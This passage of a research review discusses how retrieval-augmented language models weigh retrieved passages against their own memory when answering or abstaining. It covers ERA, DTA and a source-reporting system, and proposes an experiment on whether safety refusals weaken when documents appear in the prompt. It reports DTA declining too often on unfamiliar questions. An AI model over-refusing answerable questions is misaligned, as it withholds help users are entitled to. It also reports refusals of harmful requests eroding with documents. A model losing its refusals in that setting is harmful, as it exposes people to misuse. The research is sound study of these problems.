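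No fixed rule can be best on both sides of the crossing, so a developer who trains a model to strongly prefer the text is in effect guessing π for all its users.

### Keeping documents and memory apart

In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs for every combination of what the model knows and what the passages contain. They asked the model each question several times without passages to find out what it knew.

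| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The correct answer | Errors caused by the passages, and "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The correct answer | Wrong answers given with or without the passages, and "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers, and even the correct one |

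In the last row, the correct answer is the rejected one because the model could only have reached it by luck. Training on all the pairs teaches a model that "I don't know" is right in one situation and wrong in the other three.

ERA also gives extra weight to training examples in which the passages and the model's memory seem to conflict. One part of the system sees the question and the passages, and another sees only the question. Each divides its belief between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict score is

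$$\kappa = m_{\text{memory}}(S)\, m_{\text{docs}}(U) + m_{\text{memory}}(U)\, m_{\text{docs}}(S)$$

where *S* means supported and *U* unsupported. If memory gives 0.7 to *S* and 0.1 to *U*, and the documents give 0.1 and 0.8, then κ = 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.57. The name "conflict" is somewhat misleading. "Supported" here means that the passages contain the answer, so the part that sees only the question has to guess what a search would return. A high score need not mean that memory and the documents give different answers.

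Shin and colleagues compared ERA with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that also sorts questions by what the model knows and what the passages contain. With Llama-3.1-8B, ERA correctly answered 53.7% of answerable questions, compared with DTA's 49.0%, and declined 75.9% of unanswerable ones, compared with 59.6%. With Qwen3-8B, ERA answered many more questions correctly but declined fewer of the unanswerable ones, 40.8% compared with 47.6%. On questions about news events, which neither method had trained on, DTA declined far too often. Shin and colleagues think it had memorised patterns of refusal from its training data.

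ERA separates the two sources only during training. Its user still gets a single answer or an abstention, and isn't told where an answer came from. Pham and Tran's system reports both sources without retraining the language model. The model first writes notes on what it knows about the question, in six separate runs. A small network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many runs produced it, and attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure, but possibly". The language model then reads the question, the retrieved facts and the notes, and states what each source supports.

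One question was about the doctoral adviser of the biologist Richard Dawkins, and the researchers had removed a fact needed to answer it. All six runs named Niko Tinbergen as Dawkins's adviser, but only one added, falsely, that Tinbergen's own adviser was Karl von Frisch. The number of runs that agree is therefore a useful clue to which facts the model has learned.

Suppose the retrieved facts had named Konrad Lorenz as Dawkins's adviser, contradicting the model's own answer. Under the system's template, the response would be something like "According to the provided information, it was Konrad Lorenz. As far as I know, it was Niko Tinbergen; I am confident of this." A reader could then see the disagreement and check it.

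If the task requires a single name, a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate is correct. It trained on data in which the retrieved facts were right a quarter of the time, so the system adjusts the odds of the documents' answer to the actual share, π:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{0.25/0.75}$$

Suppose the classifier gives Tinbergen a probability of 70% and Lorenz 30%. If the facts are right a quarter of the time, the odds stay the same and the system answers Tinbergen. If they are right 90% of the time, the odds for Lorenz rise 27-fold, which raises its probability to about 92%, and the system answers Lorenz. Tinbergen's probability should then fall, but the system leaves it unchanged. The system abstains if no candidate is above 50%.

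This system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model on Pham and Tran's own test, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. The notes helped most when the retrieved facts were wrong but the model knew the answer. In these cases, Qwen answered correctly 8.2% of the time when it was allowed to use its own knowledge without the notes, and 67.0% of the time with them.

The method does not help when the model knows little. On questions about housing law, Qwen scored 2.0 with the full system and 11.4 with an ordinary prompt. On another test, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system with Llama beat most alternatives but still gave more wrong answers than right ones. The method also requires an estimate of π, which someone could make by checking a sample of retrieved pages, for example.

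### Whether documents were what was missing

The best evidence for the missing-data explanation comes from abstention. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, refusal-aware tuning without passages mostly made Qwen decline more questions of every kind, while training with unhelpful passages made it better at choosing which questions to decline.

But including documents in the training data is clearly not enough. The Trust-Align model was trained with documents and still declined many questions whose answers it had just been given. The DTA model was also trained with them, and it declined too often on unfamiliar events. What the preference pairs reward and how varied they are seem to matter at least as much as whether they contain documents. Pham and Tran's results suggest that some of the loss isn't a training problem, because an unchanged model recovered much of its knowledge when it wrote down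 what it knew before answering.

The case is weaker for refusal, because *SafeSearch* did not compare its method with chat-only training, and Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour as an agent by training only on chats without tools. The question is even less settled for verbal hedging, since Trust-Align, DTA and ERA all teach models to choose between answering and declining.

A fairly simple experiment could settle whether training can make refusal carry over to retrieved documents. Researchers would run DPO on two copies of one fine-tuned model, using the same requests and the same chosen and rejected answers. One copy would see each request alone, and the other would see it after harmless paragraphs on the same subject. Training would stop when both copies refused equally often in chat, so that a general increase in caution could not explain the result. The test would put documents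 straight into the prompt, so the model could not avoid them by not searching. It would also include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

With Δ for the change in the refusal rate when documents are added, the share of the loss that the documents in training prevented is

$$G = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{trained with documents}}}{\Delta_{\text{trained on chat}}}$$

If refusals of harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in the copy trained on chat and by 2 points in the other copy, *G* would be 90%. That would be strong evidence for the missing-data explanation, provided *G* was also high for kinds of document that were absent from training. If *G* were high only for familiar kinds, developers would have to keep adding new kinds to the training data. Repeating the experiment with documents in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the pairs would show how much data the fix requires.
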